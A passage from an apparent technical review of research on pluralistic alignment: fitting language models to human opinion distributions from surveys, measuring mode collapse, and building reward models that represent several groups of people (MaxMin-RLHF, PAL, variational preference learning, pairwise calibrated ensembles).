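| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

A baseline that gives every option the same share scores 0.178 on OpinionQA, so prompting did almost nothing for the smallest Llama. Resampling the human respondents and comparing the new sample with the original gives 0.031, which is roughly the best score any method could achieve. The trained models are about three times that distance from public opinion.

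Suh and colleagues report an improvement of up to 46%. Compared with the best prompt in their table, the improvement is 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey, which is still a large gain on unseen questions. They also tested Modular Pluralism, the system that combines community models. It picked the most common answer more often than plain prompting did, but its distance from the human distribution on OpinionQA was 0.285, worse than giving every option an equal share.

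The gains extended to groups missing from the training data. SubPOP's training set has no age groups, but Llama-2-7B's distance still fell from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18 to 29 and from 0.195 to 0.115 for people over 65. To compare groups fairly, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the prompting score and the human resampling score training closed for each group. For Llama-2-7B, it closed 38% to 54% of the gap for the 22 trained groups and an average of 43% for the unseen ones. Among the unseen groups, it closed the least for people whose race was recorded as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

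Llama-3-70B, the largest model, improved less evenly across groups. Based on the published distances, training closed 57% of the gap for people with incomes under $30,000 but only 24% for Hindus. The trained model's distance was 0.083 for men, 0.144 for Muslims and 0.157 for Hindus. Some of this difference comes from small survey samples. Muslims and Hindus each made up less than 1% of respondents in one typical poll, so even resampling the same people gives distances of 0.089 for Muslims and 0.079 for Hindus.

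A model's predictions could also improve for every group if it learned only the national average. Suh and colleagues checked for this by naming one group in the prompt and comparing the model's answers with another group's. In the human data, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. Llama-2-7B showed no such pattern before training, but reproduced it across six education levels after training on two of them.

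More training data would improve the models further, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance on OpinionQA to 0.07. Pew's panel yielded about 60 usable questions per poll for SubPOP, at 20 polls a year. Collecting enough data at that rate would take more than 60 years, so the data would have to come from many other surveys.

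### New countries are easier than new questions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied the same kind of loss to whole countries. They used the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, trained on 46 countries, and held out eight African countries and 11 with medium GDP. They also split the questions by topic, so the test could combine unseen countries with unseen topics. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1.

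The base version of Llama-3-8B seems to generalize much more easily to new countries than to new questions. On trained questions in the unseen medium-GDP countries, its score rose from 0.781 with prompting to 0.877 after training. On unseen questions in trained countries, it rose only from 0.749 to 0.770.

The researchers also ran a control that replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. If training had taught the models about particular countries, most of the benefit should have disappeared. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score was 0.613 before training, 0.823 after training, and still 0.786 after training when the prompts named random countries. Across the seven models, which ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters, between about half and nine tenths of the gain remained with random countries.

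Much of what these models learned is therefore how survey answers tend to be distributed in any country, for instance that few questions get a unanimous answer. This is useful because a collapsed model lacks it, but it is weaker evidence that the models have learned what people in a given country think. Cao and colleagues found that the answers of all the models, trained or not, varied less from country to country than people's answers do, and they advise against using such models in place of surveys for now.

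### Correcting the output and leaving the model alone

Developers can also use measured shares to improve the output of a model they can't retrain. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla and colleagues ask a model for a distribution, then correct each option's share with a regression. In their example, a model gives 60% to "a lot" when asked about trust in doctors and nurses, while the human share is 25%. They train the regression on many such pairs of model and human shares, then rescale the corrected shares to sum to 1.

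They tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, with separate questions for training and testing. The correction improved the match in 94.8% of the combinations of model, survey and prompting method, by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. The regression helped even with only one to ten human distributions. Adding a group's demographic description to the prompt had very little effect. On OpinionQA, the average score for stated distributions was 83.5 without the description and 83.4 with it.

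The correction helped most where the original estimates were crude. In one method, the researchers sampled five answers and counted them, which can only produce shares in steps of 20 points. The correction raised this method's average score across the main models and surveys from 64 to about 85. When the models wrote out percentages themselves, the gain was about five points. Claude 3.5's stated distributions on OpinionQA did not improve (91.7 before and after, without a demographic description), while OLMo-2-7B's rose from 65.4 to 79.9.

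The average also includes losses, because the correction improved the match for some demographic groups and worsened it for others. A likely reason is that the regression has too little information. If its only input is the share the model gives an option, as the training pairs imply, then two options given 20% must receive the same corrected value, whatever they mean and whoever is answering. Such a correction can make an overconfident model less confident, but it can't detect that a particular group prefers the option the model ranked third.

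### Separating beliefs from preferences

Training a model on answer letters doesn't teach it how to write. Developers still want it to prefer a clear essay to a muddled one, and they usually teach this with preference optimization. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which handles the two tasks separately. It first calibrates the model to the distribution of beliefs in a group, then trains it on preferences that are conditional on a belief.

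The reasoning is easiest to see by writing the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a sum over beliefs b:

π(y|x) = Σ p(b|x) · π(y|x, b)

The first factor is the share of the group that holds each belief, and the second is how the model responds given that belief. For the earlier education question, the calibration step would set the shares of the four positions at 54, 34, 8 and 4%. The preference step would then compare only essays that argue for the same position, so an essay opposing any spending increase is compared only with others that oppose any increase.

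This would remove much of the harm done by the exponential formula that turned a 60% majority into 98%. Even if the second step collapsed completely and the model produced a single essay for each position, its answers would be repetitive, but 4% of them would still oppose higher spending. Ordinary preference training compares essays that reach different conclusions, so it treats the popularity of a conclusion as if it were quality.

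The separation depends on the quality of the list of beliefs and of the data that link each preference to a belief. For the education question, the survey provides both the list and the shares. For most prompts, nobody has listed the possible positions, and a rater may prefer an essay for its conclusion, its style or both. The shares can also change during the preference step, because the same parameters produce the belief and the essay, so a developer would need to keep checking the shares.

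### Models can also be too diverse

So far the error to correct has been too little variety. Skobelev and colleagues argue that training on human answers has no built-in tendency towards too little or too much, and they use a simple quantity to show it. Collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn independently to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

The collision probability for the education question is 0.414, so two random adults would agree about 41% of the time. A collapsed model always gives the same answer, so its collision probability is 1. Dividing the model's value by the population's gives the collision ratio, which is 2.4 here. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse. A model that gives each option 25% has a ratio of 0.60, which means it is too diverse and gives unpopular answers more often than people do.

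Skobelev and colleagues then prove that a model close to the population in KL divergence must also have about the right amount of diversity:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof takes three steps:

1. A collision is an event that either happens or doesn't when someone draws a pair of answers. Its probability under two distributions over pairs can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them.
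2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs.
3. Because the two draws are independent, the divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers. The factors of two and one half cancel.

If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities therefore differ by at most 0.1. Cross-entropy training reduces this divergence, so training on enough data from the population should correct a model that is too diverse or not diverse enough. The bound is often loose. For the model with four equal shares, the bound is 0.59, but the actual difference is 0.16.

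A model fitted to limited data won't match the population exactly. The researchers split the expected difference in collision probability between the model and the population into three parts: the variance between repeated training runs, the squared bias, and a term that depends on whether the bias favors the population's popular answers. Variance always makes a model look more collapsed. Suppose the true split is 60/40, and two training runs produce 70/30 and 50/50. Their average is right, but their collision probabilities average 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the population. The third part can make a model look less collapsed. If every run produces 50/50, the bias takes probability away from the popular answer, and the model is too diverse.

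Skobelev and colleagues tested this on opinions by training four small instruction-tuned models on individual answers to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The table gives the median collision ratios across questions and demographic groups, as a range over the three surveys.

| Model | Before training | After training on all the data |
|---|---|---|
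| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

With more than about 3,000 examples, every model stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. But a small amount of data could do harm. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B started at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 with small datasets, then came back down as the datasets grew.

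Before training, none of the survey medians was clearly too diverse, and the clearest cases of excess variety came from other tasks. On programming problems, the same two Qwen models wrote more structurally varied solutions than people did, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level. Small models trained from scratch on a synthetic language were also too diverse when they had the least data.

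A model can have a collision ratio of 1 and still give the wrong distribution of answers. If a model swapped the human shares of "a top priority" and "should not be done" on the education question, its ratio would still be exactly 1. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B had a ratio close to 1, but its median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32 on every survey, as was every other untrained model's. Training reduced these medians to between 0.06 and 0.11. They were larger, 0.19 to 0.28, when the trained models were compared with respondents whom the researchers had kept out of both training and validation, although some of those comparisons included as few as five people.

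### Spectrum Tuning

Training only on polls teaches a model a narrow skill. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) apply the same loss to a much wider range of material. They collected more than 90 tasks that allow many acceptable outputs, drawn from over 40 sources. The outputs include one person's answers to a series of questions, poems in a set form and random draws from a numerical distribution. Each task has a description, a set of outputs and, where needed, an input for each output, such as the survey question a person was answering.

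The training procedure is short:

1. Pick a task and take its description and a set of examples.
2. Shuffle the examples.
3. Put the description first and add the examples one after another, each with its input (if it has one), its output and an end marker.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the outputs and their end markers only. The description and the inputs are context for the model to read.
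5. Update the model, move on to another task, and go through the data once.

In one out of five cases, the procedure omits the description and skips the loss on the first output, because the model would have no information from which to predict what kind of output it should be.

The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it achieves the lowest loss by spreading probability over every output that fits, in the right proportions. By the tenth output, it also has nine others from the same source, perhaps nine answers by the same person, and can lower its loss by adjusting to them. Shuffling the outputs removes any information from their order. Training for a single pass limits how much the model memorizes the particular answers in the sample.

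Sorensen and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B this way. They compared each trained model with its original base model and with the developer's instruction-tuned version, using data sources not used in training.

**Steerability** here means adjusting to examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning had often reduced it. In 76 comparisons with base models, accuracy fell significantly in 35 and rose in seven. Spectrum Tuning mostly restored the base model's level and sometimes exceeded it. When the task was to predict one person's answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy was 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The losses were much further apart, at 1.36, 1.50 and 4.10 respectively, which means the instruction-tuned model was far more confident when it was wrong.

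Each model produced 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, given only a description of the task. The instruction-tuned models gave valid outputs more than 70% of the time but repeated themselves. The base models varied more, but fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning gave valid outputs more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct. With Spectrum Tuning, Gemma averaged 40.5 distinct valid outputs per task, compared with 6.2 for the better of its base and instruction-tuned versions. The figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama.

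The evidence on open-ended chat prompts is more mixed. Human annotators judged outputs from the Gemma models on two sets of 100 prompts. Spectrum Tuning gave the most distinct valid responses on one set and did about as well as the base model on the other, where it often failed to follow instructions about length.

To test distributional alignment, the researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the three models' probabilities with seven target distributions. Of the 21 comparisons, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in ten, matched it in ten and did worse in one. The table shows three of the datasets: GlobalOpinionQA, people's ratings on a seven-option scale from a study of group deliberation, and draws from an imaginary urn.

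| Dataset and model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Deliberation, Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Deliberation, Qwen3-14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Deliberation, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |
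| Urn, Gemma 3 12B | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Urn, Qwen3-14B | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Urn, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

Spectrum Tuning does much better than instruction tuning on all three. Its clearest gains over the base models are on the urn, where the prompt contains everything needed to work out the right distribution. Its gains on human opinions are small or absent. This makes sense, since practice at matching distributions doesn't teach a model what a particular population thinks about a new subject. The more practical improvement is that the Spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers to these questions, compared with only about half for the base models.

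Further experiments changed one part of the recipe at a time. Training on tasks with a single correct answer, in the same format, gave an average divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equal amount of the varied data, so the data matter as well as the format. Starting from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model gave 0.069, the same as the standard recipe, although the outputs covered a slightly narrower range.

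On general benchmarks, the Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models and worse than instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best chat answer fundamentally conflicts with matching a distribution. If so, a developer might keep separate models for the two jobs.

### What polls can't supply

These results strongly support using measured shares where they exist. The most serious limitation is the format of the data. Suh, Cao and Skobelev and their colleagues all score opinions by the probabilities a model assigns to listed options. A model could give "should not be done" its correct 4% when it answers with a letter and still recommend higher spending in every essay it writes.

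Skobelev and colleagues' theorem is of little help here because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over a 200-token reply, and the bound is uninformative once the total reaches 1. Spectrum Tuning does train on free text, but its tests of distributional alignment also use fixed sets of answers. Matching the distribution for each question separately also doesn't ensure that one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. Jo examines how opinion training can affect a model's other behavior.

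Survey answers also go out of date. SubPOP's polls cover subjects such as the first hundred days of the Biden administration and restrictions during the coronavirus pandemic, and a model trained on them will keep reproducing those answers after public opinion has changed. Pooling surveys from different years can make this worse. Skobelev and colleagues used General Social Survey answers from 1972 to 2024, but they don't list the year among the characteristics that define their groups. On a question where attitudes have changed a great deal, the target would be an average over half a century that may not match public opinion at any time. A developer could add the date to each prompt, but the training data would still end with the latest survey.

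Coverage of populations is uneven too. SubPOP covers only the United States, and Cao and colleagues included only countries with more than 1,000 respondents. Within a country, the training targets for small groups are noisy. In a poll of 2,524 people, a group that makes up 0.7% of the sample has about 18 members, and the margin of error on a 50% share is around 23 points. A model trained to match that share exactly also learns the sampling error. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the problem grows as researchers combine attributes, because a target for a specific combination of age group, gender and religion can rest on far fewer people than a target for any one of them.

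Grouping people by their values may be more informative than grouping them by demographics. In his doctoral thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen clustered raters by the values that could explain their judgments. These clusters predicted people's judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. Polls rarely report answers by such clusters, so a developer would have to find them in individual people's judgments.

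## Reward models that represent several groups of people

Standard RLHF trains a reward model on individual people's judgments but pools them into one score per answer. The gap between two scores can reflect that 60% of raters preferred answer A to answer B. But it can't show whether 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, or whether everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by mistake. A model that always answers A fails 40% of people in the first case and nobody in the second. Researchers who trace the lost spread of views to the reward model conclude that it must score the same answer differently for people who want different things.

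### Pooled comparisons work like an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs of answers and a model that can give any answer any score.

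Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss makes the reward model's average predicted win rate for each answer match the answer's average win rate in the data, apart from a small correction for regularization. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

Suppose 60 raters rank three essays in the order A, B, C, and another 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Essay | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
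|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B comes first because everyone prefers it to C. Without C among the candidates, A would have come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If A's 60 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

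Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income user and takes 1 point away from every other user. If 20% of users have low incomes, mentioning the grant gains 1.2 points per user on average but loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't treat average benefit as an ideal, since it could give people with the most extreme preferences too much influence.

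### Predicting a distribution of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons and need no information about the raters. A wide distribution indicates that something hidden affects how people judge an answer. A summary figure, r², gives the proportion of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain.

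Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. The version with means and standard deviations had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined value revealed the mixture, even though the method was not given the instruction each rater had followed.

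The predicted distributions also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful response the higher score for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each response by the lowest 1% of its predicted distribution reduced the rate to 13.4% in the version with fixed scores. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

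That rule suits safety questions better than questions of opinion. It scores an answer roughly by the views of its harshest critics, so it would penalize any position on education spending that a substantial group dislikes. The method also predicts each answer's scores separately, so it doesn't show whether the people who like answer A are the ones who dislike answer B.

### Three rules for one disagreement

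Suppose a developer has solved the measurement problem and knows what each group wants. One group, with 60% of the population, scores answer A 1 and answer B 0. The other 40% score them the opposite way. If the model answers A with probability q, the larger group's average reward is q and the smaller group's is 1 − q. The developer still has to choose q, and three reasonable rules disagree:

- **Summed reward.** The population's average is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. It grows with q, so the model should always answer A.
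- **Max-min.** This rule makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The smaller of q and 1 − q is largest at q = 0.5.
- **Proportional matching.** The model gives each answer as often as people favor it, so q = 0.6.

| Rule | Share of A | Reward of the 60% group | Reward of the 40% group | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
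| Proportional matching | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

These results assume no regularization. A KL penalty would pull the first two towards the reference model.

Having a separate reward for each group isn't enough to preserve minority views. If the developer adds the rewards together and trains one model on the total, the minority's answer still disappears.

Max-min protects the minority but doesn't account for its size. If the groups made up 96% and 4% of the population, the model would still give each answer half the time. Max-min can also remove both views. Suppose a compromise answer C has a reward of 0.55 for each group. The model would then always give C, because an even mixture of A and B has a reward of only 0.5 for each group. This may suit people who have to share one decision, but the model would again give everyone the same answer.

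### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built a training method on the max-min rule. They first prove a lower bound on how far a single reward's parameters must be from those that fit a particular group:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the data, D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences. In a 60/40 population, the bound is then 1.5 times as large for the minority as for the majority. It is ten times as large for the minority when the majority is ten times the minority's size.

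Developers rarely know which group a rater belongs to, so the method has to find the groups:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' comparisons, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Train the language model in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the model to raise it, with the usual KL penalty.

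The researchers tested the method on Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate 60 raters from two groups with different instructions. After four rounds of sorting, every simulated rater was in the right group. They also trained single reward models on groups of equal and unequal size. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, it predicted 71.6% of that group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than random guessing.

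GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. In one pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Standard RLHF won 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group was ten times larger. But the sorting experiment used equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with standard RLHF on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. The max-min model's advantage over that baseline is modest, given that the test used only 50 prompts.

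A smaller experiment trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a majority that wanted positive sentiment and a minority that wanted brevity. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This task favors the method because a single review can satisfy both groups, which is impossible for a single position on education spending when some people want a large increase and others want none.

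### Learning individual preferences from choices

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) places each person somewhere between several learned types, which is less crude than sorting people into fixed groups. It adapts the ideal point model from psychology, in which answers are points in a space and each person prefers whichever answer is closer to their own ideal point.

The inputs are comparisons labeled with an anonymous user number. A pretrained model turns the prompt and answers into vectors, and a small network maps them into a space where distance should reflect dislike. The system also learns K prototypes, which are ideal points shared by the whole population. User i's ideal point is a weighted average of them:

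a_i = w_i1 · p_1 + … + w_iK · p_K

The weights are the latent variables, which the system infers because nobody observes them. They can't be negative, and they sum to 1. Training adjusts the network, prototypes and weights together so that people's preferred answers are closer to their ideal points. For a new user, the system learns only the weights, from a limited number of comparisons. In another version of PAL, the ideal points depend on the prompt, so a person can have different tastes on different subjects.

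PAL predicts preferences very accurately when researchers build the disagreement into the data. Chen and colleagues created artificial users with interests such as art or mathematics, who accepted statements that matched their interest and rejected others. Accuracy approached 100% once PAL had as many prototypes as there were interests and enough comparisons per user. In an image test with two groups that preferred different color filters, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a reward model with a single set of preferences.

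The result was very different with real raters. On a dataset of human judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten, so modeling several types of people added less than half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the data was collected. Raters had to follow a strict rubric, and the dataset's creators kept only those who agreed with them often enough, which removes disagreement before any reward model is trained on the data. PAL might have found little structure even without the rubric.

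Variational Preference Learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, drops the prototypes. An encoder reads a handful of comparisons by one user and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, which stands for that user's tastes. The reward model then scores an answer s as r(s, z), so the same answer can get different scores for different users. Training maximizes

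E[log p(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards a z that predicts the user's other choices. The second penalizes differences between the encoder's distribution q and a shared starting distribution p(z), which discourages overfitting to a few answers.

The experiments again used simulated users. In one test, Poddar and colleagues took an existing dataset with separate scores for helpfulness and honesty. They created one user who cared only about helpfulness and another who cared only about honesty, then kept the response pairs on which the two disagreed. The table gives the percentage of choices each reward model predicted correctly.

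| Test | Standard reward model | Distributional preference learning | Variational Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Two users, Llama-2-7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

A model with no information about which of two users is asking can't score much above 50% on pairs where they always disagree. In these results, a few comparisons can identify a user's type, but the advantage shrinks from 25 points with two types to eight with four, and real people differ in many more ways.

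Both systems aim to predict individuals. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, predicting individuals well doesn't show that a system covers the disagreement in a population. To cover that disagreement, a developer would also need a representative sample of users and a rule for drawing from it.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, aim directly at population shares. They use several reward functions and treat each one as a voter. Reward function r_j has weight α_j, and the weights sum to 1. For a prompt x and two answers, the ensemble's vote for y₁ is the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher:

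p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)]

The bracketed term is 1 if r_j prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of answers is at most ε, where p* is the share of people who prefer y₁. For the 60/40 disagreement, an ensemble of two opposed reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has no error. A single reward function can only set p̂ to 0 or 1, so its error is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

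One reward function per person would give perfect calibration, but nobody could train or store that many. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number proportional to 1/ε is enough, however large the population. A simple version of the argument starts with k people drawn at random. The average squared difference between the share of them who prefer y₁ and the population's share, p*, is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must do as well as the average, so 25 reward functions can achieve an ε of 0.01, equivalent to a typical error of ten percentage points. This assumes that a reward function can represent each person's preferences.

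The theorem guarantees that a small ensemble exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known population shares, so there is probably no efficient general method. The researchers therefore build the ensemble one member at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the shares of raters who preferred each answer, rather than on the majority's choice.
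2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's vote from the raters' share. If 60% of raters chose y₁ and the ensemble votes 100% for it, the remainder is −40 points.
3. Train another reward model on these remainders. In this example, training pushes it towards y₂.
4. Readjust all the weights to reduce the error, then return to step 2.

Eight reward models were trained this way from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. Three of the datasets contain real disagreement between human raters, with about four to eight raters per pair. The majority averaged 63% of the votes in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in the Reddit summaries. In the fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, other models supplied the scores. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single deterministic reward function could achieve. The improvement leveled off at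 about six models. The models in an ensemble also ranked answers differently from one another, with the smallest differences on the Reddit summaries.

This is better evidence about real disagreement than the tests with planted groups, but the benchmark is easy to beat because it forces a single reward function to put all its weight on one side, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to do. Halpern and colleagues justify this by arguing that the order of the rewards largely determines what a trained language model does. They tested this only indirectly, by ranking 100 sampled answers per prompt instead of training a language model on each reward.

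They also show how to remove outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often. For a chosen β of at least 2, a reward function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate, plus (β + 1)√ε. Outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them raises the calibration error to no more than (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². This guarantee is of little use in a divided population. The raters in MultiPref split 63 to 37 on average, so every reward function disagrees with them at least 37% of the time. With β = 3, the threshold is above 100%, so nothing can count as an outlier. When the method does remove outliers, it could delete the reward function of a small group that consistently disagrees with everyone else.

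Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can get the frequencies of answers wrong. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody puts B first. If all six possible orders are equally common in a second population, every pair still splits 50/50, but a third of people put B first. Comparisons of two answers can't distinguish these populations, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. A developer would have to ask people to rank three or more answers, or to pick the best of them.

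### Inferred groups may not be real communities

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), whose developers re-implemented PAL, describes PAL's prototypes as capturing fundamental preference profiles. Wu and Bodhwani object to this kind of interpretation because a component can predict choices well without corresponding to a stable value or a social group. They recommend checking whether the same components reappear in new samples, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything to simple descriptions of the raters. They also recommend that people confirm any label researchers attach to a component.

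Identifying the groups is harder when the data don't record who made each choice. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The people who prefer A may be the same people who prefer C, or they may all prefer D. The totals are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can recover the real groups from them. MaxMin-RLHF, PAL and Variational Preference Learning avoid this particular difficulty because they link each person's choices.

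Knowing who made each choice doesn't reveal why they made it. Raters of chat responses may differ mainly in whether they like long answers. A reward model that represents several groups would then preserve their disagreement about length but lose their disagreement about a topic such as education spending. Developers could reduce this risk by asking raters to compare responses that take different positions but match in length and tone.

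Halpern and colleagues answer the objection by not claiming to find groups. People's preferences change with context, and people who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so the method requires only that the ensemble's votes match the population's. This is reasonable if the aim is to match overall shares, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the system represents Muslims or people on low incomes, because nothing connects the reward functions to those people.

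### A plural reward still needs a rule for the final answer

A system with an ensemble of reward functions still needs a way to decide what the user reads. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate language model on each reward function and describe three ways to use these models. The system can collect an answer from every model and either present them together or merge them into a consensus statement. It can pick the model that best fits a preference the user has declared. Or it can choose a model at random according to the weights. In the 60/40 example, this would give A 60% of the time if each model gives its own group's answer.

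Rules that add or compare rewards also need every group's scores to be on a common scale. People's comparisons between answers don't provide one, and Poddar and colleagues found that their model learned rewards of very different sizes for different users. If the smaller group's scores in the 60/40 example ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the summed reward would always pick B, and max-min would give A two thirds of the time. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer the answer to other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1. This makes training more stable, but it assumes that everyone's preferences matter equally and discards differences in how strongly people care.

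Choosing the weights is also difficult. Wu and Bodhwani note that population weights make sense only if the components divide the population into real, non-overlapping parts. With equal weights, the result depends on how finely the population is divided. If one reward function favors answer A and another favors answer B, equal weights give each answer 50%. If the algorithm splits A's supporters into two nearly identical groups, A rises to 67% although nobody has changed their mind. Max-min isn't affected by such duplicates, but it ignores how many people hold each view.

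## Rewards with several objectives and adjustable weights

People who disagree about an answer often value the same qualities in it but weigh them differently. Suppose someone shows an assistant a weak short story and asks for an opinion. Almost everyone would want the reply to be candid and kind, but some people would accept hurt feelings to get an honest verdict, and others wouldn't. On this view, a developer can score candor and kindness separately and make their weights adjustable, without having to find out which group each rater belongs to.

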